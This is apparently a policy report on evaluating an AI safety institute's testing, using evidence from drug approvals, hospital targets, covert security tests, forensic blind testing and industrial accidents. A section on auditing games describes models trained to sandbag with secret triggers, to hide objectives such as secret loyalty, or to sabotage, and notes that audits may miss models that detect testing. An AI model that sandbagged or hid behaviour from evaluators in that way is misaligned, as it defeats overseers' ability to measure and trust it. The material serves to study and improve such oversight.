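Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the question with more data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, starting with the timing of 1,034 approvals between 1950 and 2008. Once the six-month limit applied, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month the approval rate had fallen by a factor of almost 12. No such peak existed before 1992, and when Congress shortened the limit for standard drugs from 12 months to ten, the peak moved to the tenth month. This is strong evidence that the deadlines affected when reviewers made their decisions.

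The evidence on safety is weaker, though it points the same way. Among 337 drugs, approval in the last two months before the deadline was associated with 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The odds that the manufacturer would discontinue some form of the drug were also higher, but that could have been due to chance.

Difficult drugs might take longer to review and be more dangerous, in which case the deadline would not be the cause. Carpenter and colleagues tried to rule this out by adjusting for the disease, the drug's novelty, its priority status and the company's experience, and by comparing drugs with similar ones from before 1992. These checks help, but reviewers may have had doubts that no database recorded.

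*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) examines the same concern using dates that have no legal significance. Drug regulators in the United States, Europe and Asia approve far more drugs in December than in other months. December accounted for 15% of approvals in the US data and 21% elsewhere, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly. Approvals also rise before Thanksgiving in the United States but not abroad, and before Lunar New Year in Asia but not in the West. Drugs approved in these busy periods had more reported adverse effects, especially when a regulator had approved few drugs earlier in the year. The December drugs did not appear to be more complex, and companies had not timed their applications to produce the surge.

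No regulator in the study was formally assessed on its year-end total. Cohen and colleagues suggest that staff wanted to finish pending work, and that they leaned towards approval because the number of approved drugs is visible immediately, while the harm may take years to appear. The FDA often cites the number when it asks Congress for money. A count can therefore affect the work even if nobody's pay depends on it. Removing bonuses for the number of models tested may not be enough to prevent this if the total still appears in every budget request.

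### Patents, factories and ambulances

US patent examiners must complete a set amount of work, and each promotion raises that amount, so an examiner at a senior grade has about half as long per application as one near the bottom. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through these promotions using about 1.4 million applications, which got about 19 hours each on average. As their time shrank, the same examiners searched less for earlier inventions, made fewer of the rejections that take the most work, and granted more patents. The extra patents appeared to be of below-average quality, judging partly by how the European and Japanese offices had treated the same inventions.

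The comparison is fairly convincing because it measures each examiner against their own record, and because the researchers could separate the effect of promotion from that of growing experience. An examiner in a hurry will find it easier to grant an application than to refuse it, since a refusal needs reasons. Similarly, an AI tester will find it easier to report no serious weakness, since reporting one requires a working attack.

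*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment that tested the value of more inspections at 960 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. The state regulator doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants and assigned the extra visits at random instead of letting officials pick the plants. Compliance rose only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the regulator's usual inspections, and extreme violations were the ones it punished.

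The researchers then used a model to estimate the benefit of letting the regulator choose which plants to inspect. Officials had been visiting half of the plants less than once a year and the ones they expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. Inspections that they targeted themselves reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random, so additional inspections can disappoint even if nobody cheats. Similarly, an AI institute that spends a week on each of 30 models could achieve less than one that spends months on the five most worrying, as long as the second institute has some way to identify those five.

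English hospitals provide the clearest examples of gaming, though the evidence is not experimental. In the early 2000s the government rated health service organisations mainly on whether they met a few targets, and managers could lose their jobs over poor ratings. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) collected evidence about what followed from inspectors, auditors, surveys and parliamentary inquiries.

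Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Inspectors found evidence that a third of services had "corrected" response times to bring them under the limit. The share of emergency calls that services classed as life-threatening ranged from fewer than 10% to more than 50%. At Bristol Eye Hospital, managers met a waiting-time target for new patients by delaying and cancelling follow-up appointments, which had no target. An estimated 25 or more patients lost vision over two years as a result.

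The Bristol case fits the multitask model almost exactly, with follow-up care as the unmeasured task. The ambulance figures go beyond this model, because staff changed the record or the category without changing the service. An AI safety institute could similarly count a small update as a new model, or one weakness as several. Few people had audited the figures, so Bevan and Hood could not say how common gaming was, and the worst cases do not show what a typical hospital did.

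### Testing windows before a release

Deadlines matter to AI institutes because developers often finish a model shortly before they want to release it. MeriTalk reported that President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 asking companies to voluntarily submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. As of August, the administration had not said publicly what its testing framework contained or when companies would begin using it.

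Thirty days is the upper end of the range, so a company could offer a week and still meet the request. The company also decides when the model is ready to hand over. If it changes the model in the third week, the testers get about a week with the version that people will use.

The FDA findings apply only partly to AI testing. The FDA can refuse a drug, so a deadline puts pressure on its judgment about whether to approve. The American testing centre cannot block a model's release, and when its testing period ends the company can release the model even if the tests are unfinished. A deadline is therefore more likely to leave the evaluation incomplete, and a minister who sees only the conclusion could mistake it for a thorough one.

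Deadlines would probably do the most harm to the handling of findings made late in testing. Carpenter and colleagues also examined records of the FDA's advisory committees, which suggested that deadlines left less time for final discussions and for communicating a drug's risks. In AI testing, the last steps are confirming a weakness, explaining it to the developer and checking the fix. A developer that receives a serious finding on day 29 must act on it within a day or postpone the release. Its staff will also be under pressure to meet the launch date, much as certification schedules put pressure on the people who approve new aircraft.

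An institute could easily record and publish the date it received each model, the hours its staff spent, and the planned tests they did not complete. It could also keep testing a random selection of models after release, and compare how many serious faults emerge in those that had little testing time before release and those that had more. The comparison would be rough because AISI had tested only a little over 30 models by the end of 2025, and because companies may offer the least time for the models they are most eager to sell quickly, which could be riskier for other reasons.

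### What deadlines and counts are good for

Slow review also does harm. Average review times for new drugs fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, and patients who needed those drugs got them sooner. Deadlines were only part of the reason, since the new fees also paid for more reviewers. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm overall. Cohen and colleagues estimated that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but they could not count the patients whom faster approval helped. They note that if regulators are normally too cautious, a rushed review could bring the standard closer to the right one.

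The English targets also worked in some respects. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments. By spring 2004 the figure was 5.3%, according to auditors whom Bevan and Hood cite. Some of the fall may reflect gaming, but probably not all of it.

An AI institute without deadlines could keep a company waiting for months, and a company taking part voluntarily might withdraw. An institute that published no counts of its activity could do very little for years, and nobody could tell from the harm record. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument for flat pay does not solve this problem, because it depends on staff doing useful work without a bonus. That assumption seems reasonable for researchers who chose a government salary over a much larger one at an AI company, but less so for an organisation that has lost its best people or its sense of purpose.

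Counts are therefore most useful for checking that an institute has done a minimum amount of work. An institute that tested two models in a year owes Parliament an explanation, but if it tested 30 one year and 40 the next, those counts are almost no evidence of which year's work was better. Holmstrom and Milgrom noted that factories that pay workers by the piece often monitor quality closely as well. An AI institute could do the same by having outside experts read the full logs of a few evaluations, chosen at random after the testers have finished.

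## Can an evaluator be tested with faults that someone planted?

Outside experts who read an evaluator's logs can see how the testers worked, but not which dangers they missed, because nobody has a full list of the dangers in a real AI model. An examiner can get around this by planting known faults in a few items, mixing those items with ordinary ones, and comparing the evaluator's findings with what was planted. Governments and crime laboratories have tested people this way, and AI researchers have begun to do the same.

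### How to score the answers

Every item either has a planted fault or is clean, and the evaluator either reports a fault or does not.

| | Evaluator reports a fault | Evaluator reports none |
|---|---|---|
| **Fault planted** | Hit | Miss |
| **Clean item** | False alarm | Correct clearance |

Two rates summarise the results:

Sensitivity = hits / (hits + misses)

Specificity = correct clearances / (correct clearances + false alarms)

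The examiner needs both rates, because an evaluator could reach 100% sensitivity by calling every model dangerous. Its specificity would then be zero.

Suppose the examiner plants 20 faults and the evaluator finds 16. Its measured sensitivity is 80%, but luck may have raised or lowered the score. If the true rate were 56%, the evaluator would find 16 or more only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 94%, the evaluator would find 16 or fewer about as rarely. These two rates bound the 95% confidence interval, so this evaluator might miss one serious fault in 17 or almost half of them. Finding 80 out of 100 would narrow the interval to between 71% and 87%.

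Comparing two evaluators takes more trials. Let p₁ and p₂ be their true sensitivities. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each evaluator needs roughly this many planted faults:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing an evaluator that catches 80% of planted faults from one that catches 40% takes about 20 faults per evaluator. If the second evaluator catches 60%, it takes about 80, and if it catches 70%, about 290. AISI tests too few models for anyone to add 80 doctored ones unnoticed. Smaller items are more practical, such as individual test logs with a planted incident for the reviewer to find.

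A test set usually contains a much higher proportion of faults than real life does, which makes the evaluator's warnings look more reliable than they are. An evaluator with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If 500 of 1,000 models are dangerous, it gives 400 correct warnings and 50 false alarms, so 89% of its warnings are right. If only 20 are dangerous, it gives 16 correct warnings and 98 false alarms, so 14% are right.

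### Covert tests of public agencies

In June 2015, ABC News reported leaked results showing that Transportation Security Administration (TSA) officers had failed 67 of 70 covert tests. Homeland Security staff had posed as passengers and tried to take mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints at dozens of US airports. Seventy tests were enough to show that detection was poor, since the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is about 1% to 12%. However, the testers were trying to beat the system, and ordinary smugglers might be easier to catch.

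Screeners do far better with another kind of planted threat. Software called Threat Image Projection adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* reports an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport. The two figures come from different countries, and a checkpoint involves more than reading X-rays. But the gap is so wide that the score probably depends heavily on the kind of threat planted.

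The leak quickly led Jeh Johnson, the homeland security secretary, to reassign the head of the TSA and demand new screening procedures, The Washington Times (2015) reported. The TSA also found faults in its own covert testing that year. In 2017, covert tests by the department's inspector general still found deficiencies in screeners' performance. The TSA has since taken steps to improve its tests and make better use of the results, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO).

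The public cannot tell whether detection improved, because the TSA classifies the results. Roth, the inspector general at the time of the leak, told a Senate committee that the classification was justified. Details of what screeners miss would help attackers, but without the leak few people would have known how much screeners were missing. An AI institute could publish its detection rate and keep the missed faults secret.

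GAO has covertly tested another regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), at least three times. The NRC licenses radioactive material in the United States, some of which could be used in a dirty bomb, and has transferred some of its authority to "agreement states". GAO's *Nuclear Security* describes how, in 2007, investigators obtained a genuine licence for a business that existed only on paper, altered the licence, and got suppliers to promise them a more dangerous quantity of material. According to Pillsbury's *Texas Sting Operation Increases Focus on Radioactive Material*, the NRC responded by tracking dangerous material more closely, using three databases, and by issuing new guidance on checking applicants.

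GAO tried again in 2015, with three fictitious companies that had leased empty premises. Two failed to get a licence. The third got one, and its purchase commitments added up to a quantity in a more dangerous category, GAO reported in 2016. NRC's *Response to Requests for Information* explains that the NRC wrote to the 37 agreement states about checking applicants and gave staff more training. The NRC learned in March 2022 of a test in which the investigators used forged licences. They ordered material from two suppliers, but a third order failed because somebody spotted the forgery. Afterwards the NRC reminded licence holders to verify a buyer's licence before transferring anything.

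Three attempts are too few to estimate a success rate, because stopping two out of three fictitious companies is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 9% to 99%. The tests did prove that particular weaknesses existed, and one lasted. Suppliers accepted an altered licence in 2007, and some still accepted a forged one 15 years later. An examiner should therefore repeat old tests as well as invent new ones, even if the agency has responded to every report.

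### Blind tests in a crime laboratory

The Houston Forensic Science Center analyses evidence, mostly for the city's police. Since 2015 its quality division, which is separate from the laboratory sections, has mixed fake cases with real ones. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the division had submitted 973 fake cases by the end of 2018. Analysts had completed 901 of them, all satisfactorily, and had recognised 51 as tests.

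Accredited laboratories already take proficiency tests, but analysts usually know when they are being tested. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 national study that sent laboratories both announced and blind samples. Misses and false alarms were both more common in the blind samples. A blind test is closer to everyday work than an announced one, which shows what staff can do when they are trying to pass.

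Houston's 901 results on fake cases contained no errors. If those cases resembled real ones, an overall error rate above about 0.4% is unlikely. But the audio and video section had completed only four fake cases, and four correct results are compatible with an error rate as high as 60%.

The score also depends on what counts as an error. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) covers 51 fake cases in which examiners judged whether bullets or cartridge cases came from the same gun. The examiners never declared a false match and never ruled out a true one. But they could also answer "inconclusive", which the laboratory accepted if the evidence justified it. They gave that answer for 31% of the true matches and 74% of the non-matches. Many of these answers were probably sound, because the laboratory had made some samples difficult on purpose. But anyone can avoid errors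 by never committing to an answer. An AI institute might do the same by reporting that it "found no serious weakness in the time available". If the model contained a planted weakness, whoever runs the test should count that answer as a miss.

The laboratory changed two procedures after reviewing completed cases. In one case, an analyst had captured only part of a phone's text messages, so the laboratory rewrote its instructions. In the other, a supervisor and an analyst had overlooked a ticked box requesting a fingerprint examination, so the laboratory added a third check. The official score was still 100%, which suggests that reading a few planted cases can reveal faults that the pass rate does not show.

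### Why people miss what they rarely see

Planted faults may also make evaluators better at finding real ones. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reported that people searching pictures for an object are much less accurate when it seldom appears. Other experiments have repeated the finding. In a screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

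People who rarely see a target demand stronger evidence before reporting one, decide sooner that nothing is there, and look at fewer objects, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. These habits save time, and "nothing there" is nearly always the right answer because targets are rare. But they also mean that a test full of faults may overstate how well an evaluator detects faults in ordinary work.

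The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and other researchers tried, such as forcing people to slow down or having two people search together. The only one that helped was adding short bursts of trials with frequent targets and telling people how they had done, but it also produced more false alarms.

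Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a letter T among Ls in 250 ordinary trials, 10% of which contained a T. In one version, the researchers scattered 50 extra trials throughout the task, all containing a planted T, and showed the students where it was after they answered. This raised the share of trials with a T to 25%. The students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed rare. A later experiment suggested that the planted Ts helped by making Ts seem more common, and that feedback alone did not explain the gain.

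Becker and colleagues then had people look for both a T and an O, and planted one letter more often than the other. Detection improved more for the letter they planted more often. An institute that always planted the same kind of fault might therefore train its staff to look for that kind and do little to help them find others. It would also have to plant many faults. Houston aimed for fake cases equal to 5% of its caseload, whereas a sixth of the trials in Becker's experiment were planted.

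The effect may not carry over to a tester who invents attacks on a chatbot, because that isn't visual search. Checking large numbers of test transcripts for rare misconduct is more like visual search. The AI Security Institute says that its staff manually review transcripts from all its published capability evaluations for signs that a model cheated. It also says that, to the best of its knowledge, no cheating in those results has gone uncaught. An examiner could mix in transcripts with known cheating and measure what share the reviewers catch. The added cases might also keep the reviewers more alert.

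### Games with hidden faults in AI models

In an auditing game, one team trains an AI model to have a hidden fault and another tries to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an early game in which three of four teams discovered the model's hidden objective. The game included no harmless models, so it could not measure false alarms.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an AISI game that tested whether evaluators could tell when a model was sandbagging, meaning that it hid what it could do. A red team prepared five models, of which two sandbagged on at least one task and three were benign. Two of the benign models had odd habits that might arouse suspicion, such as switching languages, and the third was a small model padded to look larger. Each sandbagging model had a secret trigger that raised its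 performance by at least ten percentage points, which proved that it had the ability. A blue team of three or four people, who did not know which models were which, then had to identify the sandbaggers, while a referee enforced the rules.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, question the models and examine their internal workings. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could also retrain the models. Nobody told the blue team its results between the phases.

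| Model | Truth | Verdict after phase one | Verdict after phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | Missed | Found |
| Oak | Sandbagging | Found | Missed |
| Baobab | Benign | False alarm | False alarm |
| Maple | Benign | False alarm | Cleared |
| Yew | Benign | False alarm | False alarm |

The blue team judged one of the five models correctly in phase one and two in phase two, which is slightly worse than the 2.5 that coin tosses would average. Its sensitivity was 50% in both phases because it caught one of the two sandbaggers each time. In phase one it caught Oak but was confident that Cedar, the other sandbagger, was the only model fit for deployment. In phase two it caught Cedar but changed its mind about Oak. Its specificity rose from zero to one in three.

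The blue team's errors were partly due to a lack of time. It never retrained Yew and never tried its best method on the hacking tasks where Oak underperformed. Taylor and colleagues think it would probably have caught Oak and cleared Yew if it had done both, but they reached this view after learning the answers. They also warn that one blue team and ten models, including five from a practice game, are too few to estimate a detection rate.

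More encouragingly, training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a task restored its full performance. The same training sometimes improved benign models too, so it did not reliably show which models were sandbagging. But an institute that only needs to measure a model's capabilities may not need to know whether it was sandbagging.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) says that both teams were internal, so it was testing itself. It published the result anyway, which lets Parliament ask specific questions, such as whether AISI's methods would do better now.

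Researchers at Anthropic have since automated the auditor, which makes many more trials possible. One of their agents uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, according to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses each time. One of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58% with the best extra tool.

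That makes 896 runs for each set of tools, enough to compare the tools fairly well on these models. The runs are weaker evidence about other faults because they cover only 14 behaviours. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so the success rate doesn't measure false alarms. The benchmark showed that some tools failed to help the agent even though they produced useful clues in separate tests, which would be hard to notice without knowing the right answers.

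Obvious faults are easier to find. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested the audit that Anthropic uses before releasing models. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of the two benign ones. However, the saboteurs had not learned to hide their behaviour, and detecting three out of three is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 29%.

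Outside reviewers remain doubtful about harder cases. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive the company's alignment assessment was. The assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour, and it might be weaker than it looked if the model could tell it was being tested. An author at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, was unsure whether, about a year later, current methods alone would reliably catch a misaligned leading model.

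### Are the planted faults any good?

A planted fault may be easier or harder to find than a real one, and the examiner often cannot tell which. In *AuditBench*, success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the planted behaviour into the model. The best tool succeeded in over 80% of runs on some groups of models and brought little or no improvement on others. A detection rate from such a test therefore measures how well an evaluator finds faults planted in a particular way.

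Examiners can reduce the problem by reusing real faults. Houston's quality division replaced some of the samples it had been buying with drugs and guns that the police were about to destroy. An AI examiner could ask a developer for an old version of a safeguard that another team had already broken, and see whether the institute finds the same weakness. That would not cover kinds of fault that nobody has discovered. Planted faults also cannot show how many real ones remain, although comparing the findings of two independent teams can give a rough estimate.

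Failing these tests is more informative than passing them. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* compares proficiency tests to calibrating an instrument, where passing does not guarantee accurate measurements in the field but failing undermines any claim to accuracy. An institute that misses a simple planted fault has a problem even if real faults look different.

Staff may also recognise the test. Houston's analysts noticed handwriting that was too neat, bullets that looked too clean, and a gun from the laboratory's own collection. One examiner correctly guessed that a case was fake because the gun "smelled familiar", though she had never examined that gun before. The centre gave analysts a gift card for each fake case they identified and charged them a dollar for each wrong guess. It then used their reasons to make later fake cases more convincing. Whoever scores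 the test can also leave out the cases that staff recognised.

Secrecy would be harder at an AI institute, which tests a few dozen models from well-known companies. A model from an unknown developer would arouse suspicion at once. The most convincing way to hide a planted fault would be to submit an altered version of a real model through the usual channel, but that requires the developer's help. The developer would then learn what the institute can and cannot detect, and could use that knowledge when the institute tests its next model.

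The person who creates a planted fault can also get the answer wrong. Houston's quality division once contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine, and an analyst correctly reported both drugs. In the firearms tests, the researchers excluded 12 comparisons because nobody could establish the correct answer. Someone else should therefore check each planted fault before the test, and a disputed miss should prompt a review of both the item and the evaluator.

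Some faults would be dangerous to make. A model that really explained how to produce a pathogen could do harm if somebody stole it. An examiner could instead plant instructions for an invented, harmless procedure, but this would make the test less realistic.

Hundl and colleagues estimate that a laboratory also needs at least two people working full-time on blind tests. AISI could probably spare two, but they should not report to the managers whose teams they test.

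## Which early signs can stand in for harms that are rare?

Planted faults show how well an evaluator finds dangers that an examiner already knows about. A minister also needs signs from the institute's ordinary work. Engineers at refineries and reactors faced this problem long before AI, and they use leading indicators, which are measurements meant to predict a rare harm before it happens. One example at a refinery is the share of safety inspections that are overdue.

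A useful leading indicator has to predict the harm and be hard to game. Prediction is difficult to check when the harm is rare, because nobody can compare the past scores of institutes that missed an AI catastrophe with the scores of those that did not. Whoever chooses the indicator has to argue that it shares causes with the catastrophe, so that whatever makes the indicator worse also makes the catastrophe more likely. Staff who know that an indicator matters will work to improve their score on it, as the multitask model predicts, and it may then stop predicting harm.

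### A refinery with fewer injuries

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a processing unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a 52-metre tower for more than three hours without letting any out, while a faulty gauge showed the level falling. The liquid overflowed, escaped through a vent stack and formed a cloud of vapour. The cloud exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

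BP judged the refinery's safety mainly by its injury rate, the number of recordable injuries a year for every 100 full-time workers. In July 2004 the site's managers told BP's head of refining that the rate was the "best ever", according to the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion. BP counted a death the same as any other injury, so the deaths of three workers at the site in 2004 raised the rate only as much as three nonfatal injuries would have. Meanwhile, leaks and spills, which engineers call losses of containment, rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004.

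Injuries and explosions at refineries mostly have different causes. Most injuries come from falls, slips and vehicle accidents. Explosions come from corroded pipes, broken alarms and badly planned restarts. A company can therefore cut its injury rate by enforcing seat belts and handrails without repairing its pipes. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of major accidents.

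The refinery's managers had other warnings. In January 2005, consultants reported an exceptional fear of catastrophe among the 1,080 employees they had surveyed. A business plan dated 15 March warned that someone would probably be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months, and the explosion happened eight days later. The CSB found that BP's refining executives had considered intervening further but decided not to because injury rates had improved.

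BP also tracked a measure closer to the real danger, the share of safety repairs and other promised actions that staff completed on time, with a target of 90%. The refinery reached 95% in 2002 but only 79% in 2004, and the manager responsible said the figure had fallen since BP dropped it from the bonus formula in 2003. The bonus may have kept staff working on repairs, but it may also have encouraged them to record unfinished work as complete, since CSB found that staff often signed off requirements that nobody had met, and the Baker panel found that the same faults kept returning in later audits. If an AI institute reports how many weaknesses developers have "closed", readers will likewise be unsure whether the weaknesses were fixed unless somebody repeats the attacks.

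The warnings also look clearer in hindsight. In 2004 the refinery ranked 79th of 82 in the country for how much of the time its equipment was available to run. Three refineries ranked lower, so no one could have identified the one that was about to explode from a poor score alone.

### A reactor with good scores

The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, grades nuclear plants using numerical indicators and inspection findings. It colours each finding green, white, yellow or red, with red the most serious, as Nuclear Engineering International explains. Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, had good scores on the indicators before its staff found a hole in the reactor lid on 5 March 2002. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) calls the hole the most serious safety issue at an American commercial nuclear plant since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

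Workers found the damage partly by luck. They were repairing a cracked nozzle, one of the tubes that pass through the lid, and it tipped over as they withdrew their machine. Beside it, acid had eaten through 6.63 inches (17 cm) of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining that wasn't designed for the job was holding back the pressure.

The acid came from the reactor's cooling water, which contains boron to help control the nuclear reaction. When this water leaks through a cracked nozzle, it turns to steam and leaves boric acid behind. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, tests had shown that the acid could eat away about four inches of steel a year, even when the leak was too small for a plant's instruments to measure directly. At that rate it would get through the lid in about 20 months. One of the NRC's indicators was coolant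 leakage, which could have stayed in the normal range the whole time.

Unlike BP's injury rate, the leakage indicator measured the right danger, but not finely enough. A test of AI models can also be too coarse if it records only complete successes, because a model that completes 30 steps of a 32-step cyberattack scores zero, just like one that fails at the first step. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* avoids this by also giving the average number of steps each model completed, which can show progress well before the first complete attack.

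Davis-Besse also had subtler warning signs. In 1999, staff had to clean boric acid and corrosion deposits off the air coolers nine times, after several years when no cleaning was needed. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the plant's operator, FirstEnergy, later admitted it had noticed the individual problems but not what they meant together. The NRC's task force criticised its own agency for similarly failing to put together what it knew, and concluded that the damage was preventable.

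The NRC also hesitated once the danger was clearer. By the end of November 2001, cracked nozzles had turned up at every other American reactor of the same make. The NRC had asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by 31 December. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until spring, so the NRC prepared an order to shut the plant down, but then agreed to let it run until 16 February. The trade magazine ENR reported that the NRC's inspector general found staff had allowed the delay largely because they worried about the cost to FirstEnergy. The commissioners objected strongly. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, their chairman, Meserve (2003), accepted part of one of the inspector general's five findings and called the others "unjustified, unfair, and misleading".

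There was less disagreement about an earlier missed chance. Boric acid deposits were already on the lid when the plant stopped to refuel in April 2000. The inspector general reviewed how the NRC had handled that outage. In *Response to Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry Case No. 03-02S*, Collins (2004) told him that NRC staff agreed their programmes needed to improve.

An institute can reduce such hesitation by deciding in advance what it will do when an indicator reaches a certain level. For example, it could promise to brief ministers within a week if any model completes an entire simulated attack. Otherwise it will have to judge how much the sign matters just when a company has the most to lose.

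### Near misses and the people who report them

Aviation gets many of its early signs from people who admit mistakes. In December 1974 an airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn pilots at other airlines. In 1976 the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, where pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report anything that worries them.

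The system protects people who report. The aviation regulator pays for it, but the space agency NASA runs it, because pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could suspend their licences. NASA's analysts may phone the reporter for details. They then remove the names and return a dated slip as proof of the report. If the regulator later discovers that the pilot broke a rule, the slip can spare the pilot a fine or suspension, provided that the breach was unintentional, the pilot reported it within ten days, and the pilot had no violation in the previous five years. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

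Texas City had much weaker protection. Its managers adopted a policy called "Just Culture", under which they promised to punish deliberate violations but not honest mistakes. The refinery's leader also stepped up punishment to create a "culture of discipline". The refinery's 2005 business plan listed as a key risk that staff were not reporting every incident because they feared the consequences. The vent stack that caused the disaster had released flammable material eight times before. CSB found that three of those releases were not in any BP database, and that BP had investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents.

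Even when reporters are well protected, voluntary reports cannot show how common a problem is. As with recorded misuse of AI, the count can rise while the true number falls, because people may report a larger share of what happens. Reports also over-represent mistakes that could get a pilot into trouble, since pilots gain most from protection when reporting those, and they omit whatever nobody noticed. They are best used for learning how things go wrong. Setting a target for reducing the number of reports would mostly lead people to report less.

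Automatic records can fill some of the gaps. The refinery's computers stored the liquid level in the tower during every restart for five years, and in more than three-quarters of those restarts it rose above the range of the gauge. Operators did not report this, and managers did not check the records. An AI institute has similar records, because its software logs what each model does during a test. It could also ask testers to report their own near misses, such as a serious weakness found by accident on the last day, or a wrong setting a colleague noticed just before the results went to the developer.

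### Faults that surface after release

An institute's mistakes are easier to count if it follows each model after release and records which serious faults its testing missed:

Missed-fault rate = faults found after release / (faults found before release + faults found after release)

If the institute finds 16 serious faults in a group of models before release, and other people find another four within a year, the institute missed 20% of the known faults. With so few faults, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 44%, but it narrows as the institute tests more models. Unlike planted faults, these are real. They also tend to appear within months, so a minister may still be in office when they do.

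The rate includes only faults that have surfaced. If outsiders found four but another four remained hidden, the institute missed eight out of 24, or 33%. This creates an awkward incentive, because the institute looks better when fewer people search after release. A government could counter it by paying an outside team to spend the same number of days attacking each released model.

Somebody also has to decide which faults the institute should have found. A developer may have introduced a fault by changing the model after the test. Models also become more capable when people build better scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools or split up a task. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that the best scaffolds in late 2024 raised success on a set of programming tasks by almost 40%. It would be unfair to blame testers for not using a scaffold that nobody had invented, but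 reasonable to ask whether they had warned that one might appear.

The institute should not make these decisions itself, because it could improve its score by ruling inconvenient faults out of scope. It could also inflate the total by labelling trivial faults as serious before release. Outside experts could prevent this by rating each fault's seriousness without knowing who found it or when.

### Two teams and the faults that neither found

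Waiting for faults to surface takes time, and the worst ones may stay hidden. If two teams test the same model before its release, the overlap between the faults they find can be used to estimate how many it has in total. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose that team A finds 12 serious faults and team B finds 10, and that six of these are the same. Team A found six of team B's ten, so it seems to catch about 60% of faults. If the 12 that it found are 60% of the total, there are 20 faults. In general, if the teams find n₁ and n₂ faults and m are the same, the estimated total is:

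N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the teams found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different faults, which leaves four of the 20 that neither found. Detection rates give the same result. Team A found six of team B's 10 faults, so it misses 40%, and team B found six of team A's 12, so it misses 50%. If the teams work independently, the share that both miss is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, or four of the 20 faults.

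With numbers this small, luck matters a lot. One fault more or fewer in common changes the result considerably:

| Faults in common | Different faults found | Estimated total | Estimated number both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17 | 24 | 7 |
| 6 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| 7 | 15 | 17 | 2 |

A larger problem is that the formula assumes the two teams find faults independently. If both teams learned from the same papers and use the same software, they will tend to find and miss the same faults. Suppose the model has 40 faults, and the teams' shared methods can reach only 20 of them. One team could still find 12 and the other 10, with six in common. They would then estimate a total of 20, and so think they had missed four faults when they had missed 24.

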